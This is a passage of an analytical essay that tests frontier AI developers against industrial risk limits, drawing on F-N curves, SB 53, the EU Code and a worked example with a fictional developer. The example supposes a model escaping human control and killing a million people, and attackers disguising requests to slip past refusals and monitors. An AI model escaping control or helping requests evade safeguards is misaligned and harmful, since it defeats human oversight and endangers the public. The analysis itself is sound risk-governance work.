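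Meta has also changed its upper limit. Its instruction for a model at the critical level used to be "Stop" and is now "Develop with Mitigations". Meta still requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower before it continues, and it has made the critical level easier to reach. A model used to qualify only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, but now it qualifies if further development could substantially contribute to one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, compares 12 earlier policies. Eight of them, including those of all four companies, contain conditions for halting development.

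### The December 2025 evaluation

The most detailed comparison of such frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria derived from the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues. The criteria covered how a company identifies, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs those decisions. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and supported each score with quotations. Two other researchers reviewed the results.

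Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found for each criterion would have scored 54%.

Companies did especially badly at defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk they are willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. The other nine, including Anthropic, mostly scored below 10%. Several companies described the outcomes they wanted to prevent. Meta scored 75% for doing so, and xAI specified more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. But no company combined severity with probability, and none scored above 10% on that criterion. No company documented a process for choosing its tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking outside advice.

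Stelling and colleagues advise developers to state the maximum risk they will accept as a probability and a severity. Otherwise, a company sets its tolerance implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders find that tolerance hard to examine. A stated figure also lets outsiders see if the company later relaxes its standards, just as they could see that HSE had tightened its limit when it moved from 500 deaths to 50.

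Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had written, so the scores don't account for good unpublished practices or broken promises. Three of them had helped write the framework from which the criteria came, so a low score partly shows that a company had not adopted that framework. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this.

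They also assessed versions that Anthropic and Meta have since replaced. For example, they found hardly any measurable standards for safeguards, but Meta has now published some. The finding about risk tolerance holds up better, since none of the four companies' current frameworks gives a maximum probability.

### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum treats capability thresholds as a compromise between risk thresholds and limits on the computing power used to train a model. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely connected to harm. Risk is hard to estimate, partly because AI may fail in new ways and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. Capabilities are easier to test than risk and are a better indicator of danger than computing power. The Forum sees a larger role for risk thresholds if estimation methods improve.

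In its later report, the Frontier Model Forum contrasts AI, where numerical estimates usually come from consulting experts, with nuclear engineering, where analysts can often start from the failure rates of components. This difference explains only half of what the frameworks do. According to the same report, developers generally decide first whether a model has a dangerous capability, and then whether the safeguards have made it acceptable to release. A capability test can answer the first question, but to answer the second, the company has to judge how much risk remains, whether or not it writes down a number.

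Where a company sets a capability threshold also depends on an unstated assumption about the number of potential attackers at each skill level. Suppose a company adds safeguards when its model can help someone with a doctorate build a weapon, but not when it can help only a specialist with 20 years of experience. This makes sense if there are so few such specialists, or so few who want to kill people, that a model that helps only them adds little risk.

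In its analysis of existing frameworks, MIRI objects that they imply unreasonable confidence. A company that relies on thresholds needs to know in advance which capabilities are dangerous, detect them in time and have safeguards that work. Stelling and colleagues found some support for this objection, as no company had shown beforehand that its thresholds and safeguards would together keep the remaining risk below its tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest on this criterion, with 50%, and half of the companies scored 10% or less.

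Some developers allow for error. OpenAI treated Astra as a possible Critical model because it could not rule the capability out, and Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that a model reaches before the threshold itself. These margins help if a test is slightly inaccurate, but not if the company has overlooked a route to harm. Nearly every company in the evaluation scored zero for having a process to identify new kinds of risk. A numerical limit would make it clearer what a company was claiming, but it would not solve this problem, because a quantitative risk assessment also omits any scenario that nobody thought of.

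### What the laws require

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws mostly leave developers to set their own limits.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers have to publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards. Developers have to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks.

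New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 appears to use California's figures.

| Rule | Harm that counts | Maximum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | None |
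| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | None |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure for deaths or damage | None |
| HSE's criterion of 2001 | 50 or more people killed | 1 in 5,000 a year for one site |

The figures in the American laws determine which dangers a developer must write about, but they do not limit how often those dangers may cause harm. A developer could write that it tolerates a 1% yearly chance of an attack with more than 50 deaths. That is 50 times HSE's limit, but SB 53 sets no limit on that chance.

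Enforcement may even discourage companies from stating a numerical risk limit. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A court would find it hard to tell whether a company had broken a promise to keep risks "acceptable", whereas the attorney general could test a promise to keep them below 1 in 5,000 a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance in any case. It depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Britain, by contrast, has inspectors who read an operator's safety report and can ask what more it could do.

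The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It covers "systemic" risks, which the Act defines by their wide effects on matters such as health, safety and fundamental rights. The definition includes no casualty figure. METR (2025) published an example framework, based mainly on the Code, in which an imaginary developer identifies its risks, analyses them and decides whether to accept them.

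For that last step, the Code calls for measurable tiers for each systemic risk. Developers must base the tiers on what the model can do, and may add estimates of risk. They then apply a safety margin and decide whether each risk, and the model's overall systemic risk, is acceptable. If any of these is unacceptable, they may not go ahead as planned.

The Code is the only one of the three sets of rules that calls for a judgement across domains, because it uses the word "overall". But it gives neither a figure for the total nor a method for combining the parts, and the total covers one model, not everything a company offers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of its framework under the Code, describes the tiers for each category but gives no calculation for adding them up.

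### Fifty people in California and in Britain

California's SB 53 and HSE's criterion both use a figure of 50 people, probably by coincidence. Suppose one developer has a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing an incident on that scale and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance. SB 53 gives both the same duties if both risks are "material". Under HSE's criterion, which sets a limit of 1 in 5,000 per year, the first developer's risk would be 50 times the limit and the second's would be a twentieth of it.

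The two rules also count victims differently. The Flixborough explosion injured 89 people and killed 28, so it would not count towards a limit on accidents with 50 or more deaths. California counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so an AI incident with the same toll would exceed its threshold if at least 23 of the injured were seriously hurt. California also counts an incident that does $1 billion in damage and kills nobody, which would not appear on an F-N curve.

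In another respect, SB 53 is closer to the British approach than the companies' policies are. It applies the same casualty figure whether a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. It also counts victims per incident, as an F-N curve does. If California changed the definition to cover only deaths and added a maximum yearly frequency, the law would set a single point on an F-N graph for several of the domains that developers now assess separately.

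California would then have to decide whether the limit applied to each model, each developer or the whole industry.

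## A worked test: one AI developer treated as a hazardous site

This example applies an industrial risk limit to a fictional AI developer whose models could kill people in four ways. The figures in the table are illustrative, not estimates for a real company, and the results depend on them.

| Hazard (illustrative) | Frequency per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 60 | 0.009 |
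| Chemical misuse | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 80 | 0.008 |
| Biological misuse | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Loss of control | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Total | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | | About 10.5 |

In the first three cases people misuse the models. In the last, a model escapes human control and causes the deaths itself.

HSE's criterion allows accidents with 50 or more deaths no more than once in 5,000 years, which is 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Taken separately, the cyberattack reaches 75% of that limit, chemical misuse 50%, biological misuse 25% and loss of control 5%. All four kill more than 50 people, so on a chemical site HSE would add their frequencies together. The total is about 1 in 3,200 a year, so the developer fails the test, exceeding the limit by 55%.

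Stelling and colleagues recommend a separate limit for each domain, but this would not account for the developer's total risk across domains. If the developer chose a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each of its four domains, it could meet every limit while its total risk rose to four times what HSE would tolerate from a chemical works.

American rocket launches provide a precedent for merging limits. According to Koessler and colleagues, the industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It then switched to one combined limit of 100 in a million to simplify licensing. The total hardly changed, since the old limits added up to 90 in a million. But a launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and 10 in a million from each of the others now passes, although it would have broken the old debris limit. A combined limit is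 therefore stricter than letting each hazard reach the full limit on its own, but more flexible than giving each a fixed share.

The flexibility would be a problem for this developer if the limit were only a single point at 50 deaths. If the developer eliminated only the cyberattack risk, its total would fall to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ and it would pass, although its expected deaths would fall by less than 0.1%. If it eliminated only loss of control, it would prevent 95% of the expected deaths and still fail.

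### The larger accidents

The sloping lines address this because they set lower frequency limits for larger accidents. The next table compares the developer's F-N curve with HSE's line, 0.01/N, and the Dutch reference value, 0.001/N², both extended far beyond the scale of industrial accidents.

| Deaths, N or more | Developer's frequency per year | British line | Frequency divided by British line | Frequency divided by Dutch line |
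|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 | 1,100 |
| 80 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 6 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,000 | 10 billion |

Adding the hazards together changes the result only in the first two rows. The cyberattack and chemical misuse would each pass alone on the British line, at 90% and 80% of the limit, but fail together. Biological misuse alone exceeds the limit by a factor of 50, and loss of control by a factor of 1,000. For disasters on that scale, the steepness of the line affects the result far more than the rule that a company must add up its hazards.

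A cap on expected deaths gives much the same answer. HSE's figure for inspectors is equivalent to 0.075 expected deaths a year for a whole site. The developer's figure is 10.5 expected deaths a year, which is 140 times higher.

A regulator could avoid such results by leaving out the largest accidents. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes an approach in which authorities base safety distances on a list of reference scenarios and ignore anything larger, such as a tank collapse. For this developer, such an approach could exclude the one scenario that accounts for nearly all the expected deaths.

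### Why the limit for one person hardly matters

The hypothetical developer's 10.5 expected deaths a year, spread over eight billion people, give the average person a risk of death of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 1 in 760 million. This is far below the 1 in a million a year that HSE regards as broadly acceptable.

The developer could cause 8,000 expected deaths a year before the average person's annual risk reached 1 in a million. HSE's ceiling for members of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would allow 800,000. It would also allow a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, because each person's risk would be exactly at the ceiling. Over a century, that is about a 1% chance of extinction.

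HSE objected to averages, so this test also considers the person most at risk. Suppose the cyberattack always hit the same region's hospitals and all 60 deaths were among 100,000 patients. Each patient's risk from it would be 9 in 100 million a year, still only about a tenth of the broadly acceptable level. Individual limits are useful near a factory because a few people live much closer to the danger than everyone else. Koessler and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators apply their individual limits to people within a mile of a power station. Harm from AI could occur anywhere, so an individual limit would constrain an AI developer only if the same small group faced the danger year after year.

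Physicists have argued over whether a risk that is tiny for each person can be too high for everyone together. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared it might create a hypothetical particle that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called that a safe limit. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that for six billion people this bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. A leader of a similar safety study at CERN, the European physics laboratory, thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

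Kent's argument is stronger. A risk of 2 in 100 million is about an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack, so each person can reasonably ignore it, but a government deciding for everybody cannot use the same reasoning. Kent added that the physicists had calculated an upper bound, and that the true risk may well have been zero.

### Extending the lines to eight billion deaths

Even if individual limits are too weak, a limit for human extinction read off the F-N graph should not be trusted, because HSE's line and the Dutch line give figures that differ by a factor of 80 billion. At eight billion deaths, HSE's line gives about 1.3 × 10⁻¹² a year, or once in 800 billion years, and the Dutch line gives about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year.

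Most of the difference comes from the slope. If both lines start from HSE's point of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, a slope of −1 gives a limit ten times higher than a slope of −2 at 500 deaths, and 160 million times higher at eight billion deaths. But HSE assumed a slope of −1 when it drew the line for its inspectors, and Stanley and colleagues show that line only from one death to 1,000.

The decisions behind the lines offer no more support. British ministers allowed the Canvey plants to stay open after considering the danger to one stretch of the Thames estuary, and the Dutch value began as a rule for filling stations. Nobody involved was asking how often it would be tolerable to kill a million people, let alone everyone. HSE did not even apply exactly the same limits to every industry, because it thought people accept some hazards more readily than others. People tolerate an industrial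 risk for the sake of a benefit, and they expect survivors to treat the injured, compensate families and change the rules afterwards, none of which would be possible after extinction.

Kent started instead from British policy on nuclear waste sites, which required operators to keep reducing the risk until it was below 1 in a million a year, for events that he assumed would kill about five people. The world's population is about a billion times that number, so he concluded that the risk of killing everyone should be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He then counted future generations too. If the Earth remains habitable for a billion years and supports ten billion people at a time, each living for 100 years, the total is 10¹⁷ lives. Including them made the limit ten million times stricter, at 10⁻²² a year.

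Kent stated his assumptions clearly, but his results depend mostly on them. The waste policy protected the small group of people most exposed to a site, and Kent used it as a limit on total deaths. If he had assumed that a typical event killed 500 people, his first limit would have been 100 times looser. He also acknowledged the objection that the calculation ignores benefits, and that such strict limits might be impossible to apply consistently. For comparison, he cited an estimate that a ten-kilometre asteroid has a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting the Earth each year. If such an impact killed everyone, this natural risk would already be 8,000 times higher than the extended British line allows.

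A limit for global catastrophe therefore has to be decided separately. Kent recommended agreeing on acceptable levels before any particular experiment came up, and including experts who had no stake in it. Whoever sets the limit would have to decide whether killing everyone is much worse than killing nearly everyone, which can't be determined from an F-N curve. The numbers of immediate deaths are almost the same, so anyone who thinks the first is much worse is giving weight to the people who would have lived later.

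### What counts as the site

The sum in the first table depends on whose hazards it includes. HSE's definition of a single activity covers all the units that one company controls in one location, but it also covers a cross-country pipeline. An AI developer could therefore count as a single activity even though its hazards are not confined to one site. A regulator could still draw the boundary around a model, a developer or the whole industry.

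A limit on each model would be closest to what companies do now. But if three models contributed equally to the invented developer's total, each would be at about half of HSE's limit, so all three would pass even though their total exceeded it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, warns that a family of models could together exceed a catastrophic threshold even if each stayed below it, partly because an attacker can combine models that are each safe alone. She suggests simulating how models interact, though she doubts the results would reliably apply to the real world.

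Drawing the boundary around the developer fits HSE's reasoning better, because one company decides what to train, which safeguards to use and who gets access, and it can shift effort from one hazard to another. However, the boundary is unclear. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the same company may both build a model and sell products that use it, that other firms adapt the model for their own purposes, and that there is no standard way to list who depends on whom. It would be hard to place the boundary if, for example, a software firm adapted the developer's model to run a water company's controls and an attacker used it to poison the supply.

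A workable rule would be to attribute to the developer any accident it could have prevented by changing its own training, safeguards or terms of access. The software firm could have a duty as well. Both companies would then count the same poisoning, but this is not a problem as long as the regulator counts it only once in the industry total.

The developer could also split in two, as a chemical company could. If it sold the models that create the cyberattack risk to a new company, the new company would have a frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the old one 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, so both would pass. Only a limit on the whole industry would apply to their combined frequency, and no single company controls the industry's total.

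### One flaw that defeats several safeguards

The sum of the four frequencies is the average number of accidents per year, whether or not the hazards are connected. The chance of at least one accident in a year does depend on how they are connected. If the four hazards are independent, that chance is practically equal to the sum, 3.1 × 10⁻⁴. If the other three only ever happened together with the cyberattack, it would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. A company could then describe all four as one event and pass HSE's 50-death test, although the expected deaths would still be 10.5 a year. The sloping line would be harder to evade, because a merged event has a larger death toll.

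Connections cause far larger errors in the figures that go into the sum. Suppose that 15 groups a year attempt the cyberattack, 10 the chemical attack and 5 the biological one. Each attempt must get past three safeguards. The model's refusals let through 1 attempt in 100, a system that monitors conversations lets through 1 in 100 of those, and checks on customers let through 1 in 10 of the remainder. If the safeguards fail independently, 1 attempt in 100,000 succeeds, which gives the three misuse frequencies in the first table.

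Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that attackers learn to disguise requests so that they get past both the model and the monitor. In such a year only the customer checks are left, and about three of the 30 attempts succeed. This possibility adds 3 × 10⁻³ to the average number of attacks per year, ten times the original total for misuse. The developer would be at more than 16 times HSE's limit, and the attacks would tend to happen close together, making it harder for hospitals and police to cope.

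The developer could give this shared failure its own row in the calculation, as nuclear engineers do when two water supplies depend on one electrical system. This works only for flaws that somebody has thought of. For other flaws, a regulator could limit how reliable a company may claim its safeguards are, as HSE did for computer-based safety systems. If the regulator applied HSE's figure of one failure in 10,000 demands to all three safeguards together, the developer's 30 attempts a year would lead to 3 × 10⁻³ successful attacks a year, the same as the flaw adds. The cap is crude, but it would stop a company from claiming a tiny risk just by multiplying several small probabilities.

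### Harm that a user causes

Three of the invented hazards require an attacker who wants to kill people. The developer might say that those deaths are the attacker's responsibility and so do not belong on its curve. Koessler and colleagues start from the legal test of whether the harm would have happened but for the model. They consider this test too broad by itself, because a widely used technology contributes slightly to an enormous number of events. They suggest that a limit might cover only harm that stems directly from developing, deploying or using the model. This would include an attack by a malicious user but not harm to workers who lost their jobs to AI.

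Kasirzadeh criticises this kind of narrowness in Anthropic's first safety policy, of 2023, which covered devastation "directly caused by an AI model". Advanced models could, for example, set off an arms race between countries and so contribute to a war without anyone using a model to start it. She is right that this would be a harm from AI, but an F-N curve for one company requires a rule that assigns each accident to somebody, and it is hard to see what share of a war a regulator could assign to one developer. Governments would need another way to deal with this kind of harm.

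For direct misuse, the causal test counts only the risk that the model adds. Suppose a group of attackers has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model and 3 in 100,000 with it. Two out of three successful attacks would not have happened without the model, so the developer's curve should include a frequency of 2 in 100,000. Counting this risk against the developer does not excuse the attackers, just as including an operator's mistakes in a chemical plant's risk does not excuse the operator. Koessler and colleagues think limits on developers are most justified where one event could do great harm and no company further down the chain could be held to account. Most of the invented developer's expected deaths come from events of this kind.

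### The increase over what?

Koessler and colleagues think a limit on existing dangers, such as cyberattack, should usually apply to marginal risk, the amount a model adds. For a new danger, such as loss of control, the increase and the total are the same. They insist on stating the increase as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. If, without AI, an attack with 50 or more deaths happened once in 50 years, a developer that raised the frequency by 1% would reach HSE's limit. If such attacks happened once in 5,000 years, the developer would have to double their frequency to reach it.

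*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that nobody can consistently enforce a rule against "meaningful uplift" for someone building a biological weapon unless the rule sets a number.

Absolute and marginal risk differ less than they seem to, because industrial limits already apply to the risk a site adds. A chemical plant's F-N curve leaves out floods, road accidents and the plant next door, so the baseline is the same place without the plant. For the hypothetical developer, the baseline is a world without any of its models.

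Problems arise when companies choose other baselines. Ziosi and colleagues find them using human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. They mention a similar principle in European transport, where a new system must be at least as safe overall as what already exists. That holds the risk steady only if the existing level is tolerable and does not gradually rise. Koessler and colleagues warn that if a developer also included in its baseline the models it expected its rivals to release, each company could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others would.

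A regulator could fix the baseline at a date before general-purpose models were widely available. That would not solve the problem of two companies with equally helpful models, neither of which adds any risk by itself. The simplest solution is to count each attack against the company whose model the attacker used. This rule has a flaw, because a company that withdrew a dangerous model would get credit even if the attackers all moved to a rival, though the attacks would show up on the rival's curve.

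### Models that last a few months

HSE states its limits per year. A chemical plant changes little from one year to the next, but an AI developer may replace its main model several times within a year. Suppose that a developer's models create a risk of 1 × 10⁻⁴ a year for eight months, and that a more capable model creates a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year for the last four. The total for the year is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which equals HSE's limit, although the annual rate of risk in the last four months is twice that limit.

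ONR will not rely solely on yearly averages at nuclear sites. A similar rule for AI could require each new model to meet the limit as if it would run for a full year.

The delay between a model's use and any resulting harm is harder to handle. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit companies' business cycle, but note that building a biological weapon may take several years. An attack could therefore come long after the developer had replaced the model that made it possible. If the developer has published the model's weights, the risk continues for as long as people keep copies.

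A regulator could count all of a model's later risk in the year it is published, just as ONR counts the eventual deaths from a release of radiation. Suppose the developer publishes one model a year, and each creates a separate risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year for ten years. An inspector who looked only at the newest model would find a quarter of HSE's limit every time. After ten years there would be ten models in circulation, with a combined risk of 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, two and a half times the limit. Counting all ten years in advance gives 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the first model, so the inspector would see the problem at once. This method would overstate the risk if attackers abandoned old models for new ones, and the developer could try to show that they did.

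### Five developers and one limit

If five developers each used all of HSE's allowance, the public would face a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident with 50 or more deaths. With five companies like the invented one, the chance would be about 1 in 650. These totals assume that the companies' risks are separate, which is reasonable for loss of control because each company has its own models that could escape.

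Multiplying one developer's risk by five is less reasonable for misuse, because there would still be only 30 groups of attackers. If they split evenly among five equally protected developers, the industry's misuse risk would still be 3 × 10⁻⁴, and adding five loss-of-control risks would bring the total to 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. But if one developer's safeguards let through ten times as many attempts and all 30 groups chose that developer, the misuse risk would rise to 3 × 10⁻³, however good the other four developers' safeguards were. Dividing the limit fairly would not prevent this, so the regulator would also need to set a minimum standard of safeguards for every developer.

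If HSE's limit applied to the industry as a whole and were split equally, each of the five companies would get 4 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 25,000 a year. The invented developer would have to reduce its total nearly eightfold. If a sixth company entered, each of the first five would have to give up a sixth of its share. A regulator could instead divide the limit by number of customers, which would favour the largest companies, or let companies trade shares, so that the reductions were made where they cost least. Trading would need trustworthy measurements. Koessler and colleagues warn that any risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Being able to sell its unused share would strengthen that incentive.

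The British rule of thumb for accident scenarios may be more practical. It would give each developer a tenth of the industry's limit, 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Five companies would use at most half, and newcomers would not force anyone to cut back until there were more than ten companies. The drawback is that part of the allowance would go unused. This would be very strict for the invented developer, because loss of control would take up half of its share and the other three hazards would have to fit into the rest.

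Any such division also assumes that one regulator has power over all the companies. If two of the five were outside its jurisdiction and each had a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁴, their combined risk would already be twice the limit, leaving nothing for the other three. HSE faced a smaller version of this problem in 1988, when it left French reactors out of its limit for the British fleet. An AI regulator could likewise cap only the developers it controls, but that would limit only their contribution, and the public's total risk could still rise.

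## Whether the risk figures can be estimated: chemical plants and AI

A regulator testing a real AI developer against a limit like HSE's would need estimates of the frequencies that are assumed in the worked example. Chemical engineers have made such estimates for decades, and their estimates for the same plant can still differ widely.

### Different analysts, different answers

In two European exercises, published in 1992 and 2002, several teams assessed the same ammonia installation. Van Xanten and colleagues cite both, along with a Dutch comparison from 2001, as evidence that the results of risk calculations depend strongly on expert judgement. An analyst has to simplify the plant enough for the software to handle, choose a model for each physical process and decide what values to enter.

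In the Dutch comparison, consultants used a variety of programs and got significantly different results. The programs were all based on a set of handbooks known as the "coloured books", but these left room for interpretation. Programmers built different models from them, and users then made their own choices about the plant and the inputs.

This became a legal problem when the Dutch limit on individual risk became binding in 2004. Nobody could say which calculation was correct, and the government did not want the legality of a house to depend on an analyst's choice of model. In 2006 it selected one program, SAFETI-NL, and in 2008 the law made it compulsory. A reference manual fixed the accident scenarios, the failure frequencies and most of the other inputs.

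### What the standard method fixed

Uijt de Haag and colleagues found that the method, which their institute, RIVM, maintains, had achieved its main aim. Results became much more uniform, and authorities and companies argued less. Companies also had to submit their input files so that inspectors could repeat the calculation. They sometimes found that the files did not match the report, often because someone had miscopied a figure.

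The easy method attracted inexperienced users. By 2010 about 190 organisations had a licence, which required one employee to take a four-day course. The whole country produced only about 250 assessments a year, so most users had little practice, and the quality of their work varied widely.

Prescribing the program in law also made it harder to improve. Every update required changing the legislation and surveying the effects on land use, and the cost of moving a contour could discourage the government from adopting better science. A company could propose a better model for its own site, but RIVM's researchers counted only two such requests in five years.

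### What it left uncertain

Van Xanten and colleagues called the robustness of the Dutch method "artificially high". Analysts got the same answer because they had to enter the same numbers, which could still be wrong.

The researchers examined in detail one type of accident, in which a road tanker's tank bursts while delivering LPG to a filling station. The liquid boils almost instantly and can burn as a fireball. For a station that handled 1,000 cubic metres a year and was supplied by tankers without heat insulation, the 1 in a million contour was 50 metres from the filling point under the prescribed method. Raising the chance of a burst during unloading by 50% moved the contour to 100 metres, and raising it tenfold moved it to 190 metres.

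A tenfold error was quite possible. The researchers traced the Dutch frequency to three studies from 1969 to 1975, mainly of steam vessels. A Dutch study published in 1982 then divided the figure by at least ten without explaining this thoroughly. HSE assumed that such explosions at fixed tanks were 40 to 140 times more frequent than the Dutch figures implied.

The prescribed frequency also left out collisions and human error, because every site was assumed to have the standard safeguards against them. Where an operator could not rule them out, an older Dutch handbook added 5 in a million a year to the basic burst frequency of 5 in 10 million a year, making the total 11 times the basic frequency.

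Other choices in the method were cautious. Under the Dutch formula for burns, the fireball from a 26.7-tonne tanker would probably kill anyone within 200 metres. That distance falls to 130 metres under HSE's formula and 70 metres under one from a standard reference work, so the area is about eight times larger under the Dutch formula than under the least cautious one. This caution may offset some of the optimism about frequencies, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

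The method also did little to help make a site safer. Because the frequencies were fixed, an operator that inspected its tanks carefully got the same figure as one that neglected them. The manual kept a physically incorrect rule about ignition so that new results would agree with old ones as far as possible. Van Xanten and colleagues blamed the prescribed method for these faults but still considered quantitative risk assessment valuable.

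### How a quantitative model of AI risk works

AI researchers have begun to make similar calculations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure.

Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, to divide the attack into stages. They then estimate the chance of getting through each stage, much as nuclear engineers estimate the chance of each failure in a sequence.

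They first give every factor a value for a world with little or no AI, based on reports of current threats, past cases and expert review. They then ask experts how the value would change if the attackers had an AI model with a certain score on Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of tasks that test hacking skill.

Invented figures show how the factors combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
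| Groups of attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $60 million |

The expected damage triples, although no single factor rises by more than 60%. A company that looked only at the success rate would expect the damage to rise to $32 million and miss $28 million of the $40 million increase.

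Nobody knows these factors exactly, so each expert gives a range for each one. A computer picks a value at random from every range, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of yearly damage. Murray and colleagues run it separately for each expert and then pool the results. If one expert's ranges imply yearly damage of $10 million and another's imply $1 billion, the final distribution includes both.

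Multiplying the four factors makes the damage estimate more uncertain than any single factor. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that each factor is between a third and three times its best estimate. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the damage runs from a ninth to nine times its best estimate. If the expert's estimate of every factor were three times too low, the damage estimate would be 81 times too low.

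A regulator would have to decide which part of such a distribution to compare with a limit. Suppose the errors are independent, as above, and the middle estimate is a fifth of the limit. The average is then about half the limit, because a few very high outcomes raise it, and the top of the 90% range is 1.8 times the limit. The developer would pass if the regulator used the middle estimate or the average, but fail if the regulator wanted to be 95% sure that the risk was below the limit. Uijt de Haag and colleagues report that RIVM uses the 95% figure, where it can, when it derives new failure frequencies for chemical plants.

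### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems of the time raised the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios, compared with no AI. The risk would rise significantly again if AI could reliably do every task in the two tests. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

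These results rest on less human judgement than the number of models suggests. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which they gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, but the study covered only one scenario. To cover more scenarios, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

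The simulated experts agreed closely with the human experts about probabilities. But they often gave much lower estimates of how much AI would increase quantities such as the number of attackers, and they predicted less total risk, with more confidence. The gap widened as the tasks in the tests became harder. If the human experts are right, simulated experts therefore understate the risk most for the most capable AI systems.

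The humans also disagreed, especially about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack. Testing an AI model cannot settle these disagreements, because they are about criminals and their victims. The tests also have a maximum score, so once a model solves every task, the estimated risk would be the same for a more capable successor.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could identify which estimates they disagree with. The results are also in dollars a year, so plotting them on an F-N curve would require adding an estimate of how many people each kind of attack would kill.

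### Orders of magnitude

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that covers every kind of danger from an AI system. Assessors begin with what the system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. They trace how each could lead to harm in society, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card that includes aggregated estimates. This method is more like a risk assessment for a whole chemical site than a model of one kind of attack would be.

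Wisakanto and colleagues do not ask for precise probabilities. Assessors choose a band, such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year". Such bands can be enough to test a limit. Suppose a developer has four separate hazards that could each kill 50 or more people, all in the same band:

| Band for each hazard, per year | Total for four hazards | Compared with HSE's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
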